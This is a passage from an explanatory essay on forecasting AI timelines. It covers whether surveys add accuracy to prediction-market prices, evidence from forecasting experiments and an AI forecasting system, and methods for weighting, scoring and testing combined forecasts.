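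All of these records draw on a small number of events. The same MATH and MMLU results count against Steinhardt's forecasters, the Metaculus crowd and the tournament's participants. FrontierMath appears in both LEAP and the AI 2025 survey, and one apparent solution to a Millennium Prize problem accounts for the misses by ESPAI and LEAP. The tournament and the later surveys together cover about 18 different AI outcomes, excluding the older Metaculus questions. Twelve of these measure how well AI does on mathematics, programming or exams. Epoch AI notes that scores on such benchmarks tend to rise together, perhaps because they reflect one underlying ability.

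The formula for the effective number of sources also applies to questions. If forecasters' errors on any two of the 18 outcomes had a correlation of 0.3, the outcomes would provide about as much information about the average bias as three independent ones. Even unbiased forecasters would see three independent outcomes all come in above their medians one time in eight, so that result would not be surprising.

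## Whether a survey adds accuracy to a market price

One argument for ignoring surveys once a market exists is that the price already reflects them. Suppose a contract on an AI milestone trades at 40 cents, and a new survey gives traders good reason to think the true chance is 50%. They buy until the price reaches 50 cents. Averaging that price with the survey's estimate would then give the survey more weight than traders thought it deserved.

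Economists call a price efficient if it equals the probability of the event given all available information. Of the events that an efficient market prices at 40 cents, 40% happen, whether a survey put them at 20% or 70%. A forecast that combines the two should therefore give the survey zero weight. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's experiments suggest that markets don't always beat polls, although he says in Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* that in theory they should "always win."

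### The regression test

Anyone with enough resolved questions can test the argument. For each question, take the market price $m$ and the survey's probability $s$ on the same day, code the outcome $y$ as 1 or 0, and fit

$$y = a + \beta_m m + \beta_s s + \varepsilon$$

If prices are efficient, $a$ is 0, $\beta_m$ is 1 and $\beta_s$ is 0, apart from chance. A positive $\beta_s$ suggests that the survey contains information the price lacks, while a negative one suggests that traders overreacted to the survey, so the best forecast is on the opposite side of the price from the survey.

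A simpler version drops the constant and makes the two coefficients sum to one, which turns the survey's coefficient into a weight $w$:

$$y - m = w\,(s - m) + \varepsilon$$

A survey can add accuracy to a market price if the market's errors are related to the gap between the survey and the price. Suppose that on many questions the price is 40 cents, the survey estimate is 60%, and 45% of the events happen. The price is too low by 5 points on average, which is a quarter of the 20-point gap. The survey's best weight is therefore 0.25, even though the survey was off by 15 points and the price by only 5.

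The same weight can be written in terms of the two Brier scores, $B_s$ and $B_m$, and the average squared gap between the forecasts, $g^2$:

$$w = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{B_s - B_m}{g^2}\right)$$

In the example, the scores are 0.27 and 0.25 and $g^2$ is 0.04, so the survey's best weight is again 0.25. If the price is efficient, the survey's score is worse than the price's by exactly $g^2$, so the survey's best weight is zero. A plain average beats the better source only if the weaker source's best weight is above 0.25.

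A nonzero weight doesn't always mean the survey adds new information. If the survey is more recent than the price, the weight may only reflect later news. A survey can also get weight because the prices are poorly calibrated. Suppose events priced at 80 cents happen 90% of the time and events priced at 20 cents happen 10% of the time. A survey whose respondents copied the price and exaggerated it to 90% or 10% would get all the weight, although they knew nothing the traders didn't. Recalibrating the prices before running the test avoids this mistake.

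### Why traders may leave information out of the price

Correcting a price takes money and effort, and the reward may be small. Suppose sellers offer 1,000 contracts at prices spread evenly between 40 and 50 cents. A trader who is sure the true chance is 50% can buy them all for an average of 45 cents and expect a profit of $50. That is little money for studying a survey carefully, and in a market with few traders, nobody else may correct the price.

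On distant milestones, the trader also has to wait years for the money. As calculated earlier, at 4% interest nobody has a reason to correct the price of a ten-year contract trading at 38 cents, even if everyone agrees the chance is 50%. A survey would then improve on the price even if every trader had read and believed it.

Many survey respondents never trade, and some researchers at AI companies may not be allowed to. Publishing the survey should pass their knowledge on to the market, but the latest ESPAI took almost two years to appear. Traders who disagree with the surveyed researchers might also read their answers without changing their minds. Sarma and colleagues observe that even coworkers with similar backgrounds and the same evidence often disagree sharply about AI timelines.

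### Markets and polls on geopolitical questions

The best experiments come from the US intelligence tournament in which the Good Judgment Project competed. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to trade in a market or to state probabilities in a poll, alone or in teams. Over 261 events, market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts. But the team polls beat the market once the researchers favored recent forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records and recalibrated the result. The team polls' advantage was largest at the beginning of questions that stayed open for a long time.

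That experiment compared different people, whereas *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) got a price and a survey from the same people. Each of 535 traders had to state their own probability before placing an order. The 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would conduct another nuclear test by a given date, stayed open for an average of 102 days. The study's Brier scores run from 0 to 2, double the scale used so far, so always answering 50% would score 0.5.

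| Forecast | Brier score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Stated beliefs, simple average | 0.283 |
| Most recent 20% of beliefs | 0.249 |
| The same, weighted by past accuracy | 0.217 |
| The same, extremized | 0.210 |
| Average of the price and the extremized beliefs | 0.210 |

Dana and colleagues took the settings for these adjustments from earlier years of the tournament rather than tuning them to the 113 questions. The combination was significantly more accurate than the price alone and did better on 85% of the questions, but it only matched the beliefs alone. The scores imply that the price and the beliefs typically differed by about 13 percentage points, which left little error for averaging to cancel. Even the best weights in hindsight, about three-quarters on the beliefs, would have improved the score only to about 0.208.

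The results also depended on timing. In the first half of the time a question was open, the beliefs scored 0.232, the price 0.271 and the combination 0.240, so adding the price to the beliefs made the forecast worse. In the second half, the price scored 0.185, the beliefs 0.191 and the combination 0.181, which was better than either alone.

Dana and colleagues tried to find out why the market missed information. If the cause had been traders' unwillingness to tie up their funds, early prices should have been poorly calibrated. But most of the beliefs' early advantage came from better distinguishing the events that would happen from those that wouldn't. They also considered whether well-informed traders had failed to find anyone to trade with, but including the beliefs behind unfilled orders did not improve the forecast.

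Limited stakes remain a possible explanation, since participants competed for leaderboard rank and their payment did not depend on their profits. The researchers also gave accurate people more weight directly, while a market does this more slowly, as good traders gain money and bad ones lose it.

The experiment only partly tests the argument about published surveys. Traders saw prices and orders when they stated their beliefs, but apparently not each other's answers, so they could not trade on the survey results. The experiment does show that prices can leave out some of what traders believe, so they can probably leave out some of what outsiders believe too.

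The design of the market also matters. *Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of market on 147 questions from the same tournament. In the first, as on Kalshi and Polymarket, each trade needed another trader to take the other side. In the second, a program was always ready to trade at a quoted price. The second kind was more accurate, scoring 0.211 against 0.245 on the 0-to-2 scale, where lower is better. The first kind did worst on questions with few traders.

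On a further 136 questions, they compared the second kind of market with team polls. The market scored 0.215 and the polls 0.203 among ordinary forecasters, and 0.173 and 0.156 among superforecasters. Neither difference was statistically significant, while superforecasters were clearly better than ordinary forecasters in both markets and polls. Part of the polls' lead came from extremizing, which also improved the superforecasters' market score from 0.173 to 0.161.

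These experiments compared markets with polls but did not combine them, so they can't show whether a combination would have beaten the better of the two. They do show that a poll's usefulness depends heavily on how researchers process the answers. An unweighted average of old and new answers may not make a market price more accurate, even when a well-constructed average of the same people's answers would.

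### Replication studies and inflation

A survey adds less if it mostly repeats the price. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled forecasts of whether 103 published findings in the social and behavioral sciences would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. Participants first answered a survey, then traded for up to two weeks for small monetary rewards. The two sets of forecasts were correlated at 0.85. The market's forecasts were off by an average of 38 percentage points and the survey's by 42, a statistically significant difference.

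Gordon and colleagues report no combined forecast, but their published averages, standard deviations and correlations are enough to run the regression test. The coefficients are about 0.87 on the price and 0.90 on the survey. The survey's coefficient has a standard error of roughly 0.55, so it could easily be zero. Adding the survey raises the share of the variation in outcomes that the regression explains from 34% to 35%.

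The two coefficients sum to far more than one because the forecasts were too close to their average. The survey's probabilities typically differed from their average of 61% by only 14 points, so the regression spreads them out. If the weights have to sum to one, which prevents this, the survey's best weight is about zero. On the usual Brier scale, a plain average would have scored about 0.194, slightly worse than the market's 0.191. The survey may have contained a little extra information, but simple averaging would not have captured it.

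The two sources also shared an upward bias. The market put the average chance of replication at 63% and the survey at 61%, but only 49% of the findings replicated. Any weighted average of the two would still have overestimated the replication rate by 12 to 14 percentage points.

Later replication projects found a similar overlap. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, survey answers and market prices had a correlation of 0.90 across 41 claims. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, the final prices and the survey averages both scored 0.61 for accuracy. The starting prices were calculated from the original studies' p-values, which measure how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect. They scored 0.64, so there is no sign that trading improved them.

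Inflation is a closer match to AI timelines in one respect, because investors can read the published surveys. Ang, Bekaert and Wei (2005), in *Do Macro Variables, Asset Markets or Surveys Forecast Inflation Better?*, compared year-ahead inflation forecasts from three US surveys with those from models based on government bond interest rates, which depend partly on how much inflation investors expect. The data ran up to 2002.

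For the main consumer price index after 1985, the typical error of the Survey of Professional Forecasters was 22% smaller than that of a standard statistical benchmark. The bond models beat the benchmark in only 10 of 120 comparisons. Ang and colleagues regressed actual inflation on the forecasts, requiring the weights to be positive and to sum to one. Surveys received most of the weight, and there was little evidence that any combination beat the surveys alone.

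Interest rates depend on economic growth and on how much investors want to be paid for taking risks, as well as on expected inflation. A model has to extract the inflation forecast from them and may do it badly, so the result doesn't show that bond prices were inefficient. The price of a contract that pays out if a milestone arrives is a much more direct forecast, so the result is mainly a warning to anyone who infers AI timelines from interest rates or share prices.

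Ang and colleagues also found that a survey's past performance did not reliably predict its later accuracy. Correcting the surveys for their earlier biases generally made the new forecasts less accurate. The Livingston survey of economists had a typical error 5% larger than the benchmark's before 1985 and 21% smaller afterwards, so a weight based on the earlier period would have been far too low for the later one.

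### An AI forecaster and liquid market prices

The clearest case of a weaker source improving a good price involves an AI system rather than a survey. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten AI agents separately search the news and estimate a probability. A supervising agent then runs further searches to settle any disagreements between their estimates. Language models tend to give forecasts too close to 50%, so the last step multiplies the log-odds by √3, which turns a forecast of 60% into 67%.

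The researchers tested the system on 322 questions about politics, economics and technology from a popular prediction market. Each question resolved in April or May 2025 and had at least 5,000 contracts traded. The system forecast each question as of five dates, making 1,610 forecasts in total, and the researchers blocked its access to the main prediction markets.

On the usual Brier scale, the system scored 0.126 and the market price 0.111. A weighted average of the two, with 0.33 on the system and 0.67 on the price, scored 0.106, better than either. The 95% interval for the system's weight ran from 0.12 to 0.47, but it may be too narrow because the five forecasts for each contract share one outcome.

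These figures imply that the system and the market typically differed by about 21 percentage points. A plain average would have scored about 0.107, so estimating the weights improved the score by almost nothing. The errors had a correlation of roughly 0.8, but the system could still add accuracy, because when two forecasts are this close in accuracy, the weaker one's weight doesn't reach zero until the correlation is about 0.94. Much of the correlation comes from outcomes that neither source could predict.

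Alur and colleagues also tested their system on 76 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws on sites such as Manifold, Polymarket and Metaculus. The system was more accurate than the market price, and combining the two was less accurate than using the system alone. On the same questions, the median forecast of a small group of superforecasters was more accurate than the price (0.074 against 0.097, where lower is better), while that of the general public was less accurate (0.104).

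The next table compares all four combinations, with Dana and colleagues' scores halved to put them on the usual scale. The first two rows use a plain average, and the last two use fitted weights. The gaps, the first two weights and all of Gordon and colleagues' scores are calculated from the published figures.

| Comparison | Price | Other source | Combination | Typical gap | Best weight on other source |
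|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana and colleagues, traders' beliefs | 0.114 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 13 points | 0.75 |
| Gordon and colleagues, survey | 0.191 | 0.205 | 0.194 | 12 points | 0 |
| Alur and colleagues, ForecastBench | 0.097 | 0.075 | 0.079 | 17 points | 0.87 |
| Alur and colleagues, liquid markets | 0.111 | 0.126 | 0.106 | 21 points | 0.33 |

The combination clearly beat the better source only in the last row, where the two sources disagreed most and were fairly close in accuracy. In the ForecastBench row, the best weights in hindsight would have scored just under 0.075. The actual combination scored 0.079 because the researchers had to estimate each question's weights from the other 75 questions.

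One reason to doubt the system's success is that it made these forecasts after the events had happened, so its searches could return pages that revealed the outcome. Such leaks would look like information the market lacked. Alur and colleagues estimate that leaks affected about 1.65% of search results. On ForecastBench, replacing every suspicious forecast with 50% worsened the score by 0.0007, much less than the 0.005 that the combination gained on liquid markets. The researchers also ran the system on live contracts, where leaks are impossible. It scored 0.100 on the 64 contracts that soon closed, compared with 0.111 for the market, but that sample is too small to tell which was more accurate.

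### From three-month questions to AGI

AI timelines differ from these tests in ways that mostly favor including a survey. According to Dana and colleagues' regression, when buyers' and sellers' offers almost met, beliefs were more accurate than prices until about three months before a question resolved, and prices were more accurate after that. When the offers were 20 points apart, beliefs stayed more accurate almost until the question resolved. A contract on AGI in the 2030s has years to run, and few people may be trading it.

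The size of this effect can't be extrapolated to long horizons. The regression adds 0.014 to the beliefs' advantage for every month until resolution, which would come to nearly 1.7 over ten years, on a scale that ends at 2. The tournament traders were also playing for prestige, and real money might attract people who correct prices more carefully. The market that Alur and colleagues used is closer to Kalshi and Polymarket in activity, but its contracts resolved far too soon to represent contracts on AGI.

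The quality of the available surveys is a reason for caution. The beliefs that beat market prices were recent and came mostly from people with good records on similar questions. ESPAI's answers are at least two years old, and its respondents have no such record, so ESPAI is more like the simple average of beliefs, which did much worse than the market price. LEAP and Metaculus are more promising because many of their forecasters update regularly and have answered questions that have since resolved.

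Sources on AI timelines often disagree widely, but this isn't enough to justify averaging them. In 2025, Manifold's traders gave AI a 57% chance of being able to do any intellectual task before 2029, while the 2023 ESPAI gave HLMI less than a 20% chance by then. Part of this gap of at least 37 points comes from the definitions, since HLMI includes physical tasks. If gaps of 37 points were typical, a plain average would beat the price as long as the survey's Brier score was worse than the price's by less than about 0.07. If the price were efficient, the survey's score would be worse by 0.14. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the actual difference in scores for AI milestones.

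The regression test won't soon show whether a survey adds accuracy to a market price. With 322 contracts, Alur and colleagues could estimate their system's weight to within about 0.18 either way. If precision grows with the square root of the number of contracts, 20 resolved AI contracts would give a margin of about 0.7, wide enough to include both zero weight on the survey and zero weight on the market.

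Until there is more data, forecasters have to choose the weights by judgment. For an actively traded AI contract that ends within a few months, giving the price about two-thirds of the weight and a good independent forecast one-third would be consistent with the AIA Forecaster result. For a milestone many years away, these studies give no reason to trust a thinly traded price more than a recent forecast from a panel with a good record, so equal weights are a sensible starting point. An old survey like ESPAI should get less weight than either.

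## Testing combination methods on past forecasts

Someone who chooses weights by judgment or formula can check them on questions that have already resolved. This is easy to get wrong, because a flexible enough method will fit almost any set of known outcomes.

### Setting up a fair test

1. Choose the questions before looking at how any method did on them. An analyst who drops awkward questions afterwards can usually make a favorite method win.
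2. Take every source's forecast from the same day, so that none of them has the advantage of later news.
3. Fit the weights, bias corrections and extremizing exponents using only questions that had resolved by that day. For forecasts made a year ahead, this rules out most of the past year's forecasts, because nobody knew their outcomes yet.
4. Score every method on the same later questions with a proper scoring rule. A rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they report what they really believe.
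5. Subtract one method's score from the other's on each question, then average the differences.

Skipping the third step does the most damage. With four sources and three resolved questions, you can usually find weights that sum to one and reproduce all three outcomes exactly, however poor the sources are, but those weights are almost useless for forecasting a fourth question.

The last step helps because questions differ in difficulty far more than methods differ in accuracy. Suppose one method scores 0.30 on a hard question and 0.03 on an easy one, and another scores 0.28 and 0.01. The second is better by 0.02 on both questions, but that difference is easy to miss when scores vary so much between questions.

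### Scoring probabilities and dates

The Brier score hardly distinguishes between very small probabilities. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 1% scores 0.980 and one who gave it 0.1% scores 0.998. The log score separates them:

$$\text{log score} = -\ln(\text{probability given to what happened})$$

Lower scores are again better. The two forecasters score 4.6 and 6.9, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.69. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens gets an infinitely bad score, so analysts usually set a minimum probability. Kahn raised individual forecasts below 0.01% to 0.01% before scoring, and used a much lower minimum for combined forecasts.

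Forecasts of dates need a score for the whole distribution. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is

$$\text{CRPS} = \int \left(F(t) - \mathbf{1}[t \ge T]\right)^2 dt$$

Here $F(t)$ is the forecast probability that the milestone arrives by time $t$, and $T$ is when it arrives. The term $\mathbf{1}[t \ge T]$ is 0 before the arrival and 1 afterwards, so the formula adds up the Brier scores for the question "has it arrived yet?" over all dates. The result is in years. For a forecast that puts all its probability on one date, it equals the number of years between that date and $T$.

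The next table shows the scores of four normally distributed forecasts centered on 2035 for a milestone that arrives in 2030. For dates, the log score uses the height of the forecast's probability curve at the actual date.

| Stated typical error | CRPS | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 years | Infinite |
| 2 years | 3.9 years | 4.7 |
| 5 years | 3.0 years | 3.0 |
| 10 years | 3.3 years | 3.3 |

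Both scores are best for the forecaster whose stated error matches the actual miss. The log score punishes overconfidence more harshly.

A forecast's long tail can dominate its CRPS. The ESPAI's mean curve for FAOL reaches 50% in 2110 and 80% in 2843. If FAOL arrived in 2030, the 733 years between those dates would add at least $0.2^2 \times 733$, or 29 years, to the score. Stopping the integral at a fixed year, such as 2100, prevents this and keeps the score proper.

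### Questions that have not resolved

Scoring only the milestones that have already arrived favors people with short timelines. Suppose 100 milestones each have a 50% chance of arriving within five years, and 50 do. On those 50, a forecaster who gave every milestone an 80% chance scores better than one who gave every milestone 50%, even though 50% was the correct probability.

| Milestones scored after five years | Brier score of the 80% forecaster | Brier score of the 50% forecaster |
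|---|---|---|
| Only the 50 that arrived | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| All 100 | 0.34 | 0.25 |

The 80% forecaster was overconfident, but looks far better when the analyst leaves out the milestones that haven't arrived.

Deadlines don't fully solve the problem, because a question about whether something will happen before 2030 can resolve "yes" years before it can resolve "no". An analyst working in 2026 should either leave out every question with a 2030 deadline, even those that have already resolved "yes", or use a deadline that has passed for all of them.

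The second option keeps more data. The analyst reads each forecaster's probability for the end of 2025 from their fitted curve, and scores it for every milestone, whether or not the milestone had arrived by then. The CRPS does the same for a range of dates if the integral stops at the present. With the log score, a milestone that has not arrived counts as

$$-\ln\left(1 - F(\text{now})\right)$$

If a milestone has not yet arrived, a forecaster who gave it a 30% chance of arriving by now receives a logarithmic penalty of 0.36, and one who gave it a 5% chance receives 0.05. The penalty for expecting a milestone too soon grows gradually as time passes without it.

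Tests on past forecasts score only the part of a forecast that covers the years so far. Two people who both gave AGI a 5% chance of arriving by 2026 get the same score, even if one expects it in 2032 and the other in 2070.

### Four economic models, 1971 to 1982

Clemen and Winkler (1986) compared the theoretically best weights with much cruder rules. They used forecasts of growth in US gross national product (GNP), a measure of the country's total output, from four economic models. Three belonged to the forecasting firms Wharton Econometrics, Chase Econometrics and Data Resources, and the fourth to the government's Bureau of Economic Analysis.

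The models forecast both nominal GNP and real GNP, which is adjusted for inflation, from one to four quarters ahead. This gave eight series, each with 45 or 46 forecasts from every model. For each new quarter, Clemen and Winkler estimated the weights from the previous 20 quarters. They scored all the methods on the same quarters, about 25 per series, leaving out those used only for fitting.

The next table shows the mean squared error for forecasts of nominal GNP one quarter ahead. Its last column compares each method with the full covariance weights, averaged over all eight series. The Bayesian and regression figures in that column were recalculated from the published results.

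| Method | Mean squared error | Average change in all eight series |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 18.17 | −18% |
| Estimated variances, correlations ignored | 18.37 | −17% |
| Bayesian, prior worth 20 quarters | 19.24 | −17% |
| Only the model with the largest last error | 19.48 | −11% |
| Only the model with the smallest last error | 21.24 | −12% |
| Full covariance, kept within the range of the forecasts | 22.07 | −7% |
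| Full estimated covariance | 25.28 | 0% |
| Regression with a constant and free weights | 30.65 | +5% |

The weights that should have been best did worse than a rule that used whichever model had just made the largest error. The rule was meant as a contrarian bet that owners would fix their model after a bad quarter.

The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.82 to 0.96. Ignoring them still worked well because it kept every weight between 0 and 1, and because the models had similar error variances, which made the weights nearly equal. Clemen and Winkler don't argue that assuming independence is realistic.

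The Bayesian method also pulls the weights towards equality. Its error for nominal GNP one quarter ahead fell from 21.62 with a prior worth four quarters of data to 18.40 with a prior worth 100. But the estimated correlations were sometimes useful. For nominal GNP three quarters ahead, the method had an error of 38.66 with its weakest prior, compared with 43.76 for the simple average.

Giving recent quarters more weight improved the forecasts slightly at best, and weighting them heavily made the forecasts much worse. Subtracting each model's average error also made the combined forecasts slightly less accurate. None of the 32 average errors differed significantly from zero, so there was little bias to remove. This correction may help AI forecasts more, because they have missed in the same direction on many benchmarks.

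### The forecast combination puzzle

Equal weights often beat weights based on what is known about the sources' accuracy. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. Wang and colleagues describe similar results in much larger tests. In the M4 competition, which compared forecasting methods on many kinds of data, a simple average came third on the yearly series, and a median of four simple models came sixth for single-number forecasts.

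Much of the explanation is that estimated weights contain errors of their own. Suppose $k$ sources have unbiased, normal errors and an analyst estimates the best weights from $n$ independent questions. On new questions, the expected error variance of the combination exceeds the lowest possible variance by the fraction

$$\frac{k-1}{n-k}$$

The numerator is the number of weights the analyst can choose freely, since the last one follows from the others. With four models and 20 quarters, the fraction is 3/16, or 19%. If equal weights had been best for the GNP forecasts, the simple average should have had 16% less error than the estimated weights. The actual reduction was about 18%, so estimation error can account for nearly all of it. With five quarters, the fraction would be 300%, which helps explain how such a short window once produced a growth forecast of −9.0%.

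Equal weights also add variance, because they are rarely the best ones. In the earlier example of a market with a typical error of four years, a survey with a typical error of five and a correlation of 0.5, equal weights have about 7% more variance than the best weights. With $n$ resolved questions, the variance of estimated weights exceeds that of the best weights by a fraction $1/(n-2)$, so it takes at least 17 questions for them to have less variance than equal weights. Even with 50 questions, their variance would be only about 4% lower.

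Adding sources makes the weights harder to estimate. With six sources and 20 questions, a forecast combined using estimated weights would have 36% more error variance than one using the best weights. This figure assumes that the sources' accuracy doesn't change.

*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) extends the case for equal weights to whole probability distributions. If the sources have the same expected score, changing the weights doesn't change their weighted average score, so the best weights maximize expected disagreement within the pool. Under a further condition, those weights are equal. The paper describes equal performance as a plausible default when people are unsure which source is better.

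A statistical test may not show which weights are better. According to *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023), standard tests of forecast accuracy can't distinguish estimated weights from equal ones when both combine the same sources, because variability in the underlying forecasts can easily hide even a large difference in accuracy due to the weights. Finding no significant difference is therefore poor evidence that the two are equally good.

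Estimated weights sometimes beat a simple average. Winkler and Makridakis (1983), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, tested five ways of estimating them and found that two beat both the simple average and the individual methods. Holden and Peel (1986), in *An empirical investigation of combinations of economic forecasts*, found that a restricted combination of economic models forecast UK growth and inflation more accurately than either the simple average or a combination with unrestricted weights. Restrictions leave an analyst with fewer things to estimate, which reduces the error that estimation adds.

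Clemen and Winkler expected unequal weights to do better when some forecasters are consistently much more accurate than others. For example, if one source's typical error is three times another's and their errors are independent, an equally weighted forecast has nearly three times the error variance of an optimally weighted one. In that case, estimated weights would on average beat equal weights after only three resolved questions. An analyst who suspects that a source is this poor could also leave it out.

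### Aggregation rules on yes-or-no questions

The Good Judgment Project provided some of the best evidence for extremizing. On 69 geopolitical questions with about 1,300 forecasters, the geometric mean of odds had a better Brier score than the mean or median probability. Extremizing the geometric mean improved the score further.

Satopää and colleagues ran a related test on data from the project's second year. They took each person's latest forecast from a fixed window, such as 30 to 60 days before a question was due to resolve, which left 49 to 60 events per window. They repeatedly drew groups of 5 to 65 people from the 100 most active forecasters and combined each group's forecasts in several ways.

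The mean probability was the least accurate, the median was better, and the average of the log-odds was better still. The partial-information model did better than all three once a group had about ten forecasters. Its typical error was about 2% lower than that of the log-odds average in the earliest window, 17% lower in the middle one and 21% lower in the last. The simple averages stopped improving at about 30 forecasters, but the model kept improving up to 65.

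The model used no outcomes, so its settings could not have been fitted to them. But all 1,000 random groups of each size were tested on the same few dozen events. Drawing more groups smooths the averages but adds no new outcomes.

Metaculus has many more questions. The next table compares four rules on 847 resolved yes-or-no questions, with a median of 78 forecasters per question. Recent forecasts get more weight in the first two columns of scores, and all forecasts get equal weight in the last two.

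| Rule | Brier, recent favored | Log, recent favored | Brier, all equal | Log, all equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 | 0.130 | 0.409 |
| The same, extremized (exponent 2.5) | 0.115 | 0.386 | 0.131 | 0.430 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.380 | 0.134 | 0.417 |
| Mean probability | 0.122 | 0.392 | 0.138 | 0.438 |

Favoring recent forecasts improved the Brier score by 0.013 to 0.016, while switching from the mean probability to the geometric mean of odds improved it by 0.006 to 0.008. Someone combining AI forecasts may therefore gain more by removing old ones than by choosing a better formula.

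When recent forecasts were favored, extremizing slightly improved the Brier score but clearly worsened the log score, which penalizes confident mistakes more. An exponent of 2.5 was probably too high. An exponent of 1.5 later did better than no extremizing on recent questions, but it was chosen after 2.5 had failed, so this is weaker evidence than a test with an exponent fixed beforehand.

The right exponent can also change over time. By Metaculus's own measure, its forecasts were 22% underconfident before 2020 but only 4% afterwards. An exponent fitted to the early questions would have made the later forecasts too extreme. Refitting the exponent to the latest 100 questions each time produced extremized forecasts that were almost indistinguishable from the plain ones over about 200 questions.

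Metaculus' own weighted prediction had a Brier score of 0.110, better than any rule in the table. But that score covers only 722 of the questions, and the rest may have been harder than average.

*Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared 21 rules for combining forecasts. Many of them give more weight to people who show signs of being good forecasters, such as narrower ranges, longer comments, higher quiz scores and a willingness to change their minds after discussion. Only six of the rules could be applied to all three data sets, because the largest set recorded only probabilities.

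| Data | Questions | Range of Brier scores across rules |
|---|---|---|
| Replications of published findings | 25 | 0.11 to 0.15 |
| Geopolitical events, small discussion groups | 155 | 0.09 to 0.10 |
| Geopolitical events, Good Judgment Project | 304 | 0.06 to 0.08 |

An extremized average did best on at least three of the four performance measures in each set of data. The plain average was among the worst on at least two. But Hanea and colleagues chose how strongly to extremize by maximizing performance on the same questions, which gave the extremized average an unfair advantage. On the replication data, their formula turned an average of 60% into 77% and one of 70% into 94%. They also caution that Brier score differences of about 0.01 are hardly enough to rank the rules.

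Extremizing worked partly because, more than 84% of the time, the average forecast was on the right side of 50%. On AI benchmarks, forecasters have often been on the wrong side. The domain experts in the 2022 tournament gave a 21.4% chance to the MATH result that AI later achieved. Extremizing their forecast with an exponent of 4/3 would have lowered it to 15% and worsened its Brier score from 0.62 to 0.72.

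### Cross-validating Cooke's performance weights

Roger Cooke's "classical model" weights experts by their performance on calibration questions, whose answers the researchers know or will soon learn. Experts give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each quantity. They score well for statistical accuracy if the true values fall inside their ranges about 90% of the time, and well for informativeness if their ranges are narrow. Each expert's weight is based on the product of the two scores, and experts below a cutoff for statistical accuracy get no weight.

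Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, tested performance weights on 33 panels of 4 to 21 experts. Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 panels when scored on the same questions used to set them. Colson and Cooke then set the weights using 80% of each panel's questions and scored them on the remaining 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights still did better in 26 panels, which would happen by chance only about one time in a thousand.

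*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 panels, and performance weights did better than equal weights in 42 of them. The combined score was typically 1.6 times as high with performance weights as with equal weights. The ratio was 2 when one expert was so good that the method gave that expert all the weight, and 1.4 otherwise. This supports Clemen and Winkler's view that unequal weights are most useful when forecasters differ a lot.

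Performance weights outperformed equal weights because they were more informative, not because they were more accurate. Their average statistical accuracy on the held-out questions was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. Someone who mainly wants ranges that contain the truth as often as they should might still prefer equal weights. Performance weights also did better only on average. In one panel, they beat equal weights on the questions used to set them but lost on the held-out questions, whatever share of the data Colson and Cooke used for fitting.

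Earlier tests disagreed, partly because some of them left out one question at a time. Colson and Cooke argue that this method is biased against performance weights. In their example, one expert puts a coin's chance of heads at 80% and another puts it at 20%. Each expert's weight is proportional to the probability they gave to the observed tosses. After five heads and five tails, the experts get equal weights and the combined forecast is 50%.

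If an analyst leaves out one tail, the other nine tosses have one more head than tails, so the first expert gets 80% of the weight. The combined forecast then gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. Leaving out a head causes the same problem in reverse, so the combination scores badly on all ten tosses even though 50% fits them well. Fitting the weights on earlier questions and scoring the forecasts on later ones avoids this, because removing a later outcome doesn't change the mix of earlier ones.

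The way analysts combine distributions can matter as much as the weights they give experts. In a US study of foodborne illness, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their medians was 533, but the median of their pooled distributions was close to the correct answer of 200. Across 570 estimates, Cooke and colleagues found that the typical error from averaging medians was 46% larger than from pooling distributions with equal weights, and 65% larger than from pooling them with performance weights.

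Applying Cooke's method to AI would require calibration questions about AI. Hanea and colleagues note that measuring accuracy reliably takes many more questions when experts give probabilities of events than when they give ranges for quantities. A survey could therefore measure accuracy better by asking for ranges for benchmark scores or company revenues than by asking for the probability that each will pass some threshold.

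### How many questions a test needs

Suppose two methods' Brier scores differ by 0.01 on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.1 from question to question. The standard error of the average difference is $0.1/\sqrt{n}$. For the average to be two standard errors from zero, the test needs

$$n = \left(\frac{2 \times 0.1}{0.01}\right)^2 = 400$$

independent questions. These numbers are realistic. If many events each have a 60% chance, a method that correctly says 60% beats one that says 50% by 0.01 on average. It does better by 0.09 when an event happens and worse by 0.11 when it doesn't, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.1.

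With 400 questions, the test would miss the difference about half the time, because the measured difference would often fall below two standard errors by chance. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 800 questions. If the methods were closer, with one correctly giving a probability of 55% and the other giving 50%, the test would need about 1,600 questions to detect the difference even half the time.

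If the results are correlated, the effective number of questions follows the same formula as the effective number of sources, with ρ as the correlation between the score differences on any two questions. If ρ is only 0.05, the effective number stays below 20 however many questions there are.

| Questions | Effective number at ρ = 0.05 | Smallest difference that reaches two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
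| 20 | 10.3 | 0.062 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 0.049 |
| 400 | 19.1 | 0.046 |
| Unlimited | 20 | 0.045 |

A true difference of 0.01 would be less than half a standard error, however many questions the analyst added.

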